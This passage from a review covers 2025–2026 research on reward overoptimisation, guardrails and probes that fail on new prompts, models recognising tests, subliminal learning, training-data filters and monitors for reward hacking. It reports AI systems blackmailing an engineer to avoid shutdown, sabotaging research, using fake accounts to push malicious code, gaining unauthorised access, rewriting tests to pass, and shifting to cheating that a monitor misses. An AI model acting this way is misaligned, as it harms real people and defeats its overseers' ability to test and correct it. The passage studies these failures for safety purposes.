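Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then used it to correctly predict the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

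Noise like that in the 1,000-candidate example cannot fully explain the drop after the peak, because with that kind of noise the gold score would keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues think that the α term includes the regressional effect, and that β mostly reflects the extremal one, because optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. This reading of the curves is plausible, but they did not test the mechanism separately.

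They did not expect an adversarial effect, because they considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that the formulas might fail for stronger models. The experiment also treated the gold model as the truth. With real people, there would be a further gap between the answers they prefer and the answers that are good.

### Reward models since 2022

Later work found similar curves with other training methods, including some that adjust a language model directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The problem remains without a reward model because the proxy is implicit in the training data and the method.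 A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), adds that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but helps less each time.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the largest possible gain in true reward is roughly

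$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), further optimisation cannot raise the limit and may do harm. Ten times as much data increases the useful K by only about 2.3.

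They tested the effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy without label noise, the best gain followed the square root of log M with an R² of 0.992. Log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, while growth in proportion to M reached only 0.571. The results therefore support steeply diminishing returns much more strongly than they support the exact formula.

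Aouad and colleagues compare the whole process to choosing among independent draws from a bell curve with noisy feedback, much like the 1,000-candidate example. The comparison suggests that a model this simple can describe the gains from optimisation quite well, but it is less useful for predicting how the gold score falls.

The gold score does not have to fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy with the same error on every answer still ranks them all correctly, so best-of-n sampling does no harm. It also describes work by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the kinds of answers that optimisation produces.

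In *Better Call Reward*, a deliberately extreme case, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer legal questions but rewarded it only on a proxy score for citations, legal jargon and length. Its accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50.0 percent, which is chance, to 7.2 percent, while the proxy score rose steadily during training.

Most of the fall came from missing answers rather than wrong ones. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90.0 to 10.9 percent. The reward favored responses longer than the limit of 256 tokens (pieces of text) allowed, and the answer was supposed to come last, so long responses ran out of space before reaching it. This is a clear trade-off between length and answering. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had also learned to avoid answering. They deliberately wrote a bad proxy by hand,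 so the size of the fall is weak evidence about the reward models that developers actually use.

Many developers now have a language model grade answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the grade as true quality plus bias plus noise. The bias includes a preference for long answers and flattery. Grading an answer many times with the same grader averages out the noise but not the bias, so checking for the bias requires a different grader or different criteria.

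Changing the criteria during training can weaken the effect. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method by Yang and colleagues that randomly drops some criteria at every step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. This makes any single criterion harder to exploit. The method cannot help with a property that no version of the rubric includes, and *RubricArmor* notes that it leaves the rubric's defects in place.

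### Do larger models do better?

The evidence on model size is mixed, partly because "larger" can refer to the model that gives the score or the model trained against it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists results in both directions. Larger reward models usually make better proxies, but more capable agents have often exploited badly specified rewards more, getting higher proxy scores and lower true ones. Gao and colleagues found little difference between the two sizes of language model they trained.

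Two studies from 2026 found that larger or more capable models did better, but the problem did not disappear. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* studied models that handle images as well as text and found that larger ones exploited the reward less often. With the better of the rewards tested, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, still did so 11.9 percent of the time.

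*SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents a specification and a set of visible tests, then ran held-out tests on the finished programs. Weak and strong models alike passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker models scored much lower than the stronger ones on the held-out tests. The strongest models had the smallest gap between their two scores, though none had closed it.

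## 2025 and 2026: AI safety tests passed by systems that fail elsewhere

An AI system can pass a safety test and still fail elsewhere in two ways. First, a developer may train a model until it behaves well in the test, but the model may still misbehave in situations the test left out. Second, the test may itself be a trained program, such as a classifier that flags harmful requests. Developers may tune the classifier until it scores well on a benchmark, a published set of examples with agreed answers, but it may still misjudge requests from other sources. The two cases need separate evidence because improving the model's behavior would not fix a poor classifier.

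### Training a model on scenarios like the test

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, with some blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic's own Claude 4 models had the problem too, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces it mainly to a gap in their safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats with users. In the dilemmas, the model worked as an agent with a goal and tools such as email, and it came across an unethical way to reach the goal. Chat training had been enough when people mostly chatted with the models, but it did not carry over to this setting.

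Kutasov and colleagues measured the problem with three honeypots (scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave), which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of runs on average. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, it misbehaved much more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

The researchers first trained the model on scenarios much like the test. They used about 10,000 transcripts, and the assistant resisted the temptation in every one. This reduced the rate only from 22 to 15 percent.

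They then kept the same kind of scenario but changed the answers. While generating the transcripts, they gave the assistant extra instructions, for example to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules. They removed those instructions before training. The assistant still did the right thing in every example, but it now tended to explain why. The best version reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and about three times as much data brought it to about 1 percent.

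These scenarios still resembled the test, so a low score could simply mean that the model had learned the test. Kutasov and colleagues also used a held-out automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. They report that training on test-like scenarios lowered the honeypot rate but did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

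Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had some of this training. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training scenarios it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is not controlled, but it shows that a near-zero score on this test was a poor guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere.

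### Training that teaches reasons

The most efficient training data looked quite different from the test. In these conversations, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks the model for advice, so the model has nothing to gain and no action to take. About 3 million tokens of this data worked as well on the honeypots as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. Of the versions compared, the resulting model also showed the least overall misbehaviour in the held-out audit.

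The improvement seems to have come much more from the quality of the answers than from the choice of situations unlike the test. Before training, the researchers had a model rewrite each piece of advice to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document about how its models should behave. Without that step, the honeypot rate was 19 percent, hardly better than the original 22.

Other training data also improved the honeypot results. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The gains from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. In another experiment, adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat training made the honeypot results improve slightly faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

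A smaller experiment suggests why examples of good behaviour may not be enough. Anthropic trained models on identical examples of preferences about cheese, but gave them different reasons for those preferences in a separate training stage. The models then showed different values in areas the examples had not covered, such as art and transportation. The cheese examples fit both sets of values, much as two S-boxes can have the same differential uniformity while only one has rotation symmetry.

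This evidence is limited because Anthropic's researchers tested their own company's models, mostly small and medium-sized ones. They also tried many datasets and kept those that did best on the honeypots, so they selected the method partly by its honeypot results, even when the training data did not resemble the honeypots. A fall from 22 to 1 percent is probably too large to be explained by luck in that selection, but the wider audit is the better check. Kutasov and colleagues add that these methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards if its training encouraged that.

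### Guardrail classifiers on new prompts

A guardrail is a classifier that flags harmful requests to a language model or harmful answers from it. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0 percent, but scored 33.8 percent on the new ones. Young reports that every guardrail did worse on the new prompts.

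That comparison overstates the problem for some guardrails, because 93 percent of the new prompts are harmful, compared with about 62 percent of the public ones. A guardrail that lets nearly everything through will therefore score much lower on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. Young's totals for harmful and harmless prompts allow a fairer comparison. The ranges below cover every possible result on the ten harmless prompts in the new set.

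| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

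The three guardrails with the best public scores really did get much worse. The other two caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so the 26-point fall in LlamaGuard's accuracy comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts. This also weakens Young's recommendation to choose a guardrail by the size of the gap between its scores on the two sets, since LlamaGuard-3-8B was equally poor on both.

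One possible explanation is that the best guardrails had trained on the public prompts, or on others much like them, though Young does not claim to have proved this. The new prompts may also be harder, since Young wrote them in styles expected to succeed. The set is small, but its margin of error of 8.2 percentage points is far too little to explain Qwen3Guard's fall.

Young also ran five of the guardrails with seven different versions of their instructions. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point, which Young took as a sign that it had learned what harm means. But its accuracy also fell more than any other model's on the new prompts. Consistent accuracy under different instructions is therefore little evidence that a guardrail will stay accurate on different requests.

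Two guardrails also sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it, producing the kind of content they were supposed to block. An accuracy score doesn't reveal this fault. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did this in 11.1 percent of its responses, although it had the smallest gap between public and new prompts. Young counted these cases automatically and checked only a sample by hand.

### Probes that learned the wording

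Other detectors, called probes, are simple classifiers that take as input the numbers a language model computes while processing a prompt. If harmful prompts produce recognisably different numbers, a probe may be able to flag them. Several groups had reported near-perfect accuracy with this method. In *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), probes correctly classified more than 98 percent of new prompts from the datasets used to train them, but caught between 0 and 43 percent of the harmful prompts in two unfamiliar datasets.

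To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length the same. The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37 percent of these new prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the new prompts, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 percent. The probes had evidently relied heavily on phrasing.

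The original benchmarks could not have shown this, because phrasing and harm were correlated in them. Even a classifier that only counts words and short phrases usually scored above 95 percent on the familiar data. Changing one property while holding the other fixed separated phrasing from harm.

The probes may still have contained information about harm despite their very low detection rates. A probe gives each prompt a score and flags those above a cut-off. If all the scores in a new dataset are lower, the probe may miss every harmful prompt even though it still ranks them above the harmless ones. Each probe had also trained on only one dataset of harmful prompts, so it had little chance to learn what such prompts have in common.

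### Leaving out whole datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, avoids both problems. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, combined 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in total and measured AUC. This is the probability that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, so it does not depend on a cut-off. The results for a probe on one language model were:

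| Test data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Held-out parts of the training data | 0.996 |
| Official test sets from the same sources | 0.997 |
| Datasets left out of training altogether | 0.912 |

The probe still does far better than chance (0.5) on unfamiliar datasets, but it puts about 88 pairs in every thousand in the wrong order, compared with 4 in the standard test. Across four language models, the gap between the standard test and unfamiliar datasets ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

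The official test sets were held out from training, but they did not reveal the problem because their prompts still had the characteristics of their sources. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could label prompts from these datasets correctly just by recognising the source. A classifier that Fomin trained to identify a prompt's source was right 96.6 percent of the time.

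Fomin also examined which features of the input the classifier relied on. If feature j has weight w_j in the full classifier and w_j^(−i) after retraining without dataset i, its retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A value near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is missing, while a value near or below 0 means its usefulness depended on one particular dataset. In the models Fomin examined this way, between 28 and 44 percent of the most important features depended on particular datasets. The S-box analysts similarly examined a finished table for structure that its scores did not measure.

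Standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight or removing the signals that identify a dataset, did not close the gap. Fomin still found the probes useful because they detected some kinds of attack better than several widely used guardrails with the same false-alarm rate. None of these measurements covers an attacker who studies a particular defence and adapts to it. Fomin cites work from 2025 in which researchers got past twelve recent defences this way.

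*Poly-Guard* (2025) compares 19 guardrails in eight domains and concludes that they are not merely overfitted to narrow categories. Guardrails that did well on one part of a domain, such as messaging on social media, tended to do well on its other parts, such as streaming. But performance differed clearly between domains, so a good result in one predicts performance on closely related material better than on more distant material.

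### Models that recognise a test

Like Ofria's simulated organisms, a language model can behave differently when something in its input suggests a test, which makes good results hard to interpret. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released in November 2026. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in a test of its alignment. Suspicion this common leaves few runs that show how the model behaves without it. At that rate, the model would be unsuspecting in only 40 of 1,000 runs. Even if it behaved perfectly in all 40, its true rate of misbehaviour when unsuspecting could be as high as about 7 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

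A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought, so Anthropic tried to measure how often models acted on it by examining their internal activity. By this measure, awareness of being in a test shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 percent for Claude Opus 5. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that these figures don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the other test results for the effect of this awareness.

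Leaving out runs in which a model mentions a test is only a partial solution. Anthropic chose the main case studies for one audit this way, but warned that the method was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness of being tested.

Training may add to the problem. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that developers can easily put training pressure on a property they meant to hold out for testing. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) Training on honeypots, for example, might teach a model to recognise them. In that way, training on test-like scenarios could lower the test score without improving behaviour elsewhere, though Kutasov and colleagues' results don't show whether this happened.

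### When real people were inside the test

Several incidents in 2026 let researchers compare behaviour in tests with real effects. In one, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off and internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

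In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulation for AISI. In its reasoning, the model often treated the people it was targeting as part of the simulation, on invalid grounds. A model that believes it is in a test may therefore behave worse, because it treats the consequences as unreal.

But the belief does not fully explain the attacks. Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less prominent problems. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. That seems sensible, because the same reasoning appeared when the people were real.

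Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. Either would lead to fewer bad actions in a test, so only behaviour outside tests could distinguish them.

The incidents also provide evidence that safety tests can predict behaviour elsewhere. Earlier in the summer, Anthropic had reported three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests by another company. It blamed those cases and the AISI incident partly on poor security and partly on two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Anthropic had described both faults in its reports on earlier models. The earlier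 assessments had therefore found the right kinds of fault, although this did not prevent the incidents. The reports are weaker evidence that the tests could have predicted how often the faults would appear or how much harm they would do.

Anthropic found the three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model might have had internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed them in August, while preparing material for the evaluation group METR, and found a fourth incident among them. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. This far more thorough search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. However, it used a Claude model to judge the behaviour of Claude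 models, and the reviewing model might share some of their blind spots.

### METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also makes an overall case that the company's models are safe enough to use. It argues that unknown severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. For misalignment limited to certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low. The difference makes sense, because a test can easily miss behaviour that appears only in situations the test does not include. The report lists as one of its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

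METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the models' alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the case for low risk will weaken as models become more capable, even if the test results stay the same.

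Perrin could examine every entry of the Russian S-box, but METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages. METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

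### Keeping benchmarks useful

A benchmark can become less informative over time. Models may train on its published questions, people may start using AI in new ways, or the leading models may all score about the same. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, not all of them about safety, in which 29 could no longer separate the leading models well. This was true of 54.5 percent of benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9 percent of those less than two years old, so replacing old benchmarks with new ones helps less than one might expect.

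Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who develop safety benchmarks. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but did not know whether anyone used it. Li and colleagues note that software usually has version numbers and warnings about outdated releases, but benchmarks have no similar system. Researchers continue to cite old benchmarks and reuse their data after conditions have changed.

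The developers also described disagreement about which AI responses are harmful, a difficulty that S-box designers don't have. A developer of a mental-health benchmark held repeated training sessions and several rounds of labelling because even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree. Some interviewees saw such disagreement as an obstacle to overcome. Others thought it reflected real differences in what people consider safe. If so, a benchmark with one agreed answer per question leaves those differences out.

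Those who worked in industry did not use published benchmarks for their safety decisions. They relied on internal tests, records of real use, feedback from users, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Five people recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media cannot represent the whole field. But the preference is understandable, because companies can update internal tests as a product and its users change. However, companies rarely share these tests, so outsiders have little chance to find out what the tests miss.

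## 2025 and 2026: filters applied during AI training

Unlike a safety test, a training-time filter acts while the model is still learning. A data filter removes some examples before the model trains on them. A reward filter flags some of the model's own attempts at a task during reinforcement learning, and the developer discards those attempts or lowers their reward. Both filters measure a property of the text or attempt, not what the model learns from the material that passes, so developers have to test the trained model to find that out.

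### A preference carried by numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. It occurs in distillation, where one model (the student) trains on text that another model (the teacher) has written. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open models and describe the steps:

1. Tell the teacher that it loves a certain animal.
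2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Throw out every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
4. Train the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about the animal.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent when the teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. When the teacher was misaligned, a student trained on its numbers gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

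The filter worked as intended. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the format check removed 23 to 38 percent of the number data in the original experiments, and the remaining lists did not mention any animal. The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. This suggests that the numbers did not contain a message in an ordinary code, because a different model should have been able to learn that too.

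### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about this for a teacher and a student that start with identical parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If training moves the teacher a short distance and the student then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, that step cannot move the student away from the teacher's new parameters, and it usually moves the student towards them. This holds for any inputs, even ones unrelated to what the teacher learned.

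The reason is a short calculation. Let d be the change in the teacher's parameters, and let J be the matrix that turns a small change in parameters into a change in outputs on the chosen inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student reduces the squared difference, its step is proportional to JᵀJd, and the overlap of that step with d is proportional to

$$d^{\top}J^{\top}J\,d = \lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

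J depends on the inputs, but the overlap is never negative. When the inputs are number lists, the overlap is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on how the teacher continues them.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats the theorem as a local statement, which covers the student's first step from the shared start but does not guarantee that later steps go the same way. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed, whereas the teacher that loved owls only had an instruction in its prompt. The theorem therefore helps explain why a shared start matters but does not strictly predict the best-known result.

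Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied subliminal learning beyond the first training step. They used a small handwritten-digit recognition network with ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned the digits. The student started from the same initial parameters as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It still recognised 55 percent of real digits on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

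On 78 percent of steps, the direction that improved the match also very slightly improved digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora trained a student with this overlap removed from each step, it matched the spare outputs about as well as the first student, but its digit recognition fell to 10 percent.

### How close the parallel with S-boxes is

This is the closest AI parallel to unmeasured structure in an S-box. The filter checks the form of each list but does not detect a regularity in the lists, so running it again would not remove that regularity. The regularity comes from the teacher model that wrote the lists, much as the relation used in the 2026 attack on AES comes from field inversion.

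But anyone who has an S-box can check whether it commutes with rotation, because that depends only on the table. Whether the number lists pass on a preference also depends on the student model. The same file might make one model prefer owls and have no effect on another, so a developer could examine every number in it and still not know what a given student would learn.

Subliminal learning is also much less dependable than a symmetry in a table. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. The rank of the correction limits how complicated it can be. For a teacher that loved wolves, the share of answers from a Qwen model that mentioned wolves changed with the rank:

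| Training | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|
| None | 8.9% |
| Rank 8 | 20.8% |
| Rank 32 | 50.4% |
| Rank 256 | 22.0% |
| Rank 512 | 10.3% |

The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. At LoRA rank 32, leaving out the system prompt used in the student's training cut the share from 50.4 to 12.9 percent. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact of LoRA and of the training context.

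Their results make accidental transfer look less likely in ordinary use, but their paper's title is slightly too strong. Kitkana and Arora found the effect in a small network without LoRA. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the GPT-4.1 result depended on LoRA, which many such services use.

Other follow-up work has also had mixed results. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites one group that passed on traits by choosing which data to train on, and two that found the effect brittle. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested faithful paraphrases in ordinary language, using two AI judges and a keyword filter to catch any mention of the trait. Of five animal preferences, two passed strongly to the student, two weakly and one not detectably. No human checked the paraphrases, so small differences in meaning may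 have got through.

A teacher may be able to pass on a preference without writing anything. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had students write invented words or numbers, which a judge with a favourite animal then scored. The students received only the scores. The judge's preference influenced the student's in 17 of the 46 usable combinations of model, animals and type of text. The shifts were small: a typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7 percent, and often there was no measurable change in the animals that students named. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of a different model family, which fits the idea that the two models need a common origin. They also tested judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and some of those dispositions appeared in the students' answers.

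### Removing a subject before training

A data filter is more likely to work when the unwanted material is visible in the documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help with weapons as well as medicine. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data.

Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list. This removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version sent the flagged documents in the final phase to a classifier, which cut the share removed in that phase from 9.4 to 5.0 percent. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

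O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with a public multiple-choice test of background knowledge, chosen as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The original test was a poor proxy, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side, on which the filtered models did no better than chance.

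The filtered models were also hard to teach the removed subject later. Several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can usually undo safeguards that developers add after training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on the removed subject for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the models still showed substantial resistance to learning it. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the strongest of the added safeguards they tested, but not the effect of the filter.

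Filtering did not appear to reduce general ability. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on 53 subjects outside biology and on tests of common sense and reading. These models are small and had little training by current standards, so the result may not fully hold for larger models with more training. A more capable model might work out more of the missing material from the remaining data.

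The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the passage that contained the answer. The filter's score could not have shown this, because it measures how accurately the filter sorts documents. Models learn to read scientific passages by training on all sorts of documents, which the filter correctly kept.

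How much this matters depends on where the passage comes from. If a model can find it with a search tool, a person could often find it too, so the model adds less. A company that runs its own model could even benefit from the limit by supplying the removed material only to users it trusts. For models that anyone can download, O'Brien and colleagues recommend several layers of defence. One added safeguard made it harder for models to use the passages, but no combination they tried withstood every attack.

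They also tried adding false documents about the subject. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect the false documents still made the models better at guessing.

### Cheating that passes the tests

Reward filters mostly target reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied it with an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model submits both its solution and the program that tests it, so it can cheat by changing the test.

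The researchers first had OpenAI's o4-mini write 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2 percent of these, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. Models trained on this set hardly ever cheated at first. But after reinforcement learning that rewarded any passing solution, one model, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated on more than 96 percent of the puzzles. Without the earlier training on o4-mini's solutions, the same reinforcement learning had made it better at solving puzzles without cheating.

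Not every model was so easily affected, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed close to zero. But where the habit took hold, it spread to other programming tasks. On a standard set of these, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions that cheated rose from 3 to 38 percent, and the cheating took a different form. (Anthropic had earlier found that Claude models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved in unrelated settings.)

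In this experiment, removing the cheating solutions before training kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any method tried. Penalising cheating during reinforcement learning also brought the cheating rate below 20 percent on the puzzles, and the largest penalty cut it from 38 to 15 percent on the other tasks. Both methods depended on knowing exactly which solutions cheated, which is much easier in arithmetic than in most work people want from AI.

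Further training on solutions chosen by a less accurate filter can lower a model's accuracy. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) compares two filters for choosing which of a model's solutions to keep. 88 percent of the solutions kept by the first filter passed a check for genuine reasoning, compared with 71 percent for the second. Training on the second set lowered the model's accuracy from 19.6 percent to 15.4 percent, about the same result as training on a random selection.

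### When the monitor knows only one kind of cheating

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the same puzzle that allows three kinds of cheating, with a monitor that detects only one. Penalising the attempts the monitor flagged stopped that kind of cheating, but the model learned another kind and used it on about 26 percent of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

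In a toy experiment from the same paper, a small model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and a faulty reward gave extra points for the words "actually", "exactly", "quite" and "indeed". The monitor flagged only the first three. Trained with a penalty for flagged answers, the model learned to say "indeed" every time.

Ward and colleagues propose using the monitor without letting it change the reward. Their method adds two sets of new parameters to the model. Flagged attempts update only one set, which the developer deletes after training. On the puzzle, this brought all three kinds of cheating close to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. The unflagged kinds never became common, presumably because the flagged kind still earned its full reward during training, so training did not push the model towards an alternative.

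Training against a monitor can also teach a model to hide the behaviour from it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how well it will work during training. Two AI judges did about equally well on a fixed set of examples, but the model trained with one solved 19.4 percent of programming problems honestly, and the model trained with the other solved only 12.7 percent.

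Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors whose mistakes were random. At 70 or 90 percent accuracy, these did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate. With the 90 percent monitor, cheating earned about 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, so training favoured honesty. Real monitors repeat the same mistakes, so their errors are bias rather than noise, a distinction that also matters when grading answers against a rubric.

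Discarding flagged attempts puts less pressure on the model than penalising them. In these experiments, discarding had advantages with only one of the two types of monitor, and some models learned to cheat with either method. Light penalties did not stop the cheating at all. Easier problems helped, probably because the model could earn more reward honestly. No method eliminated cheating without some loss of performance.

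### A filter with no mistakes

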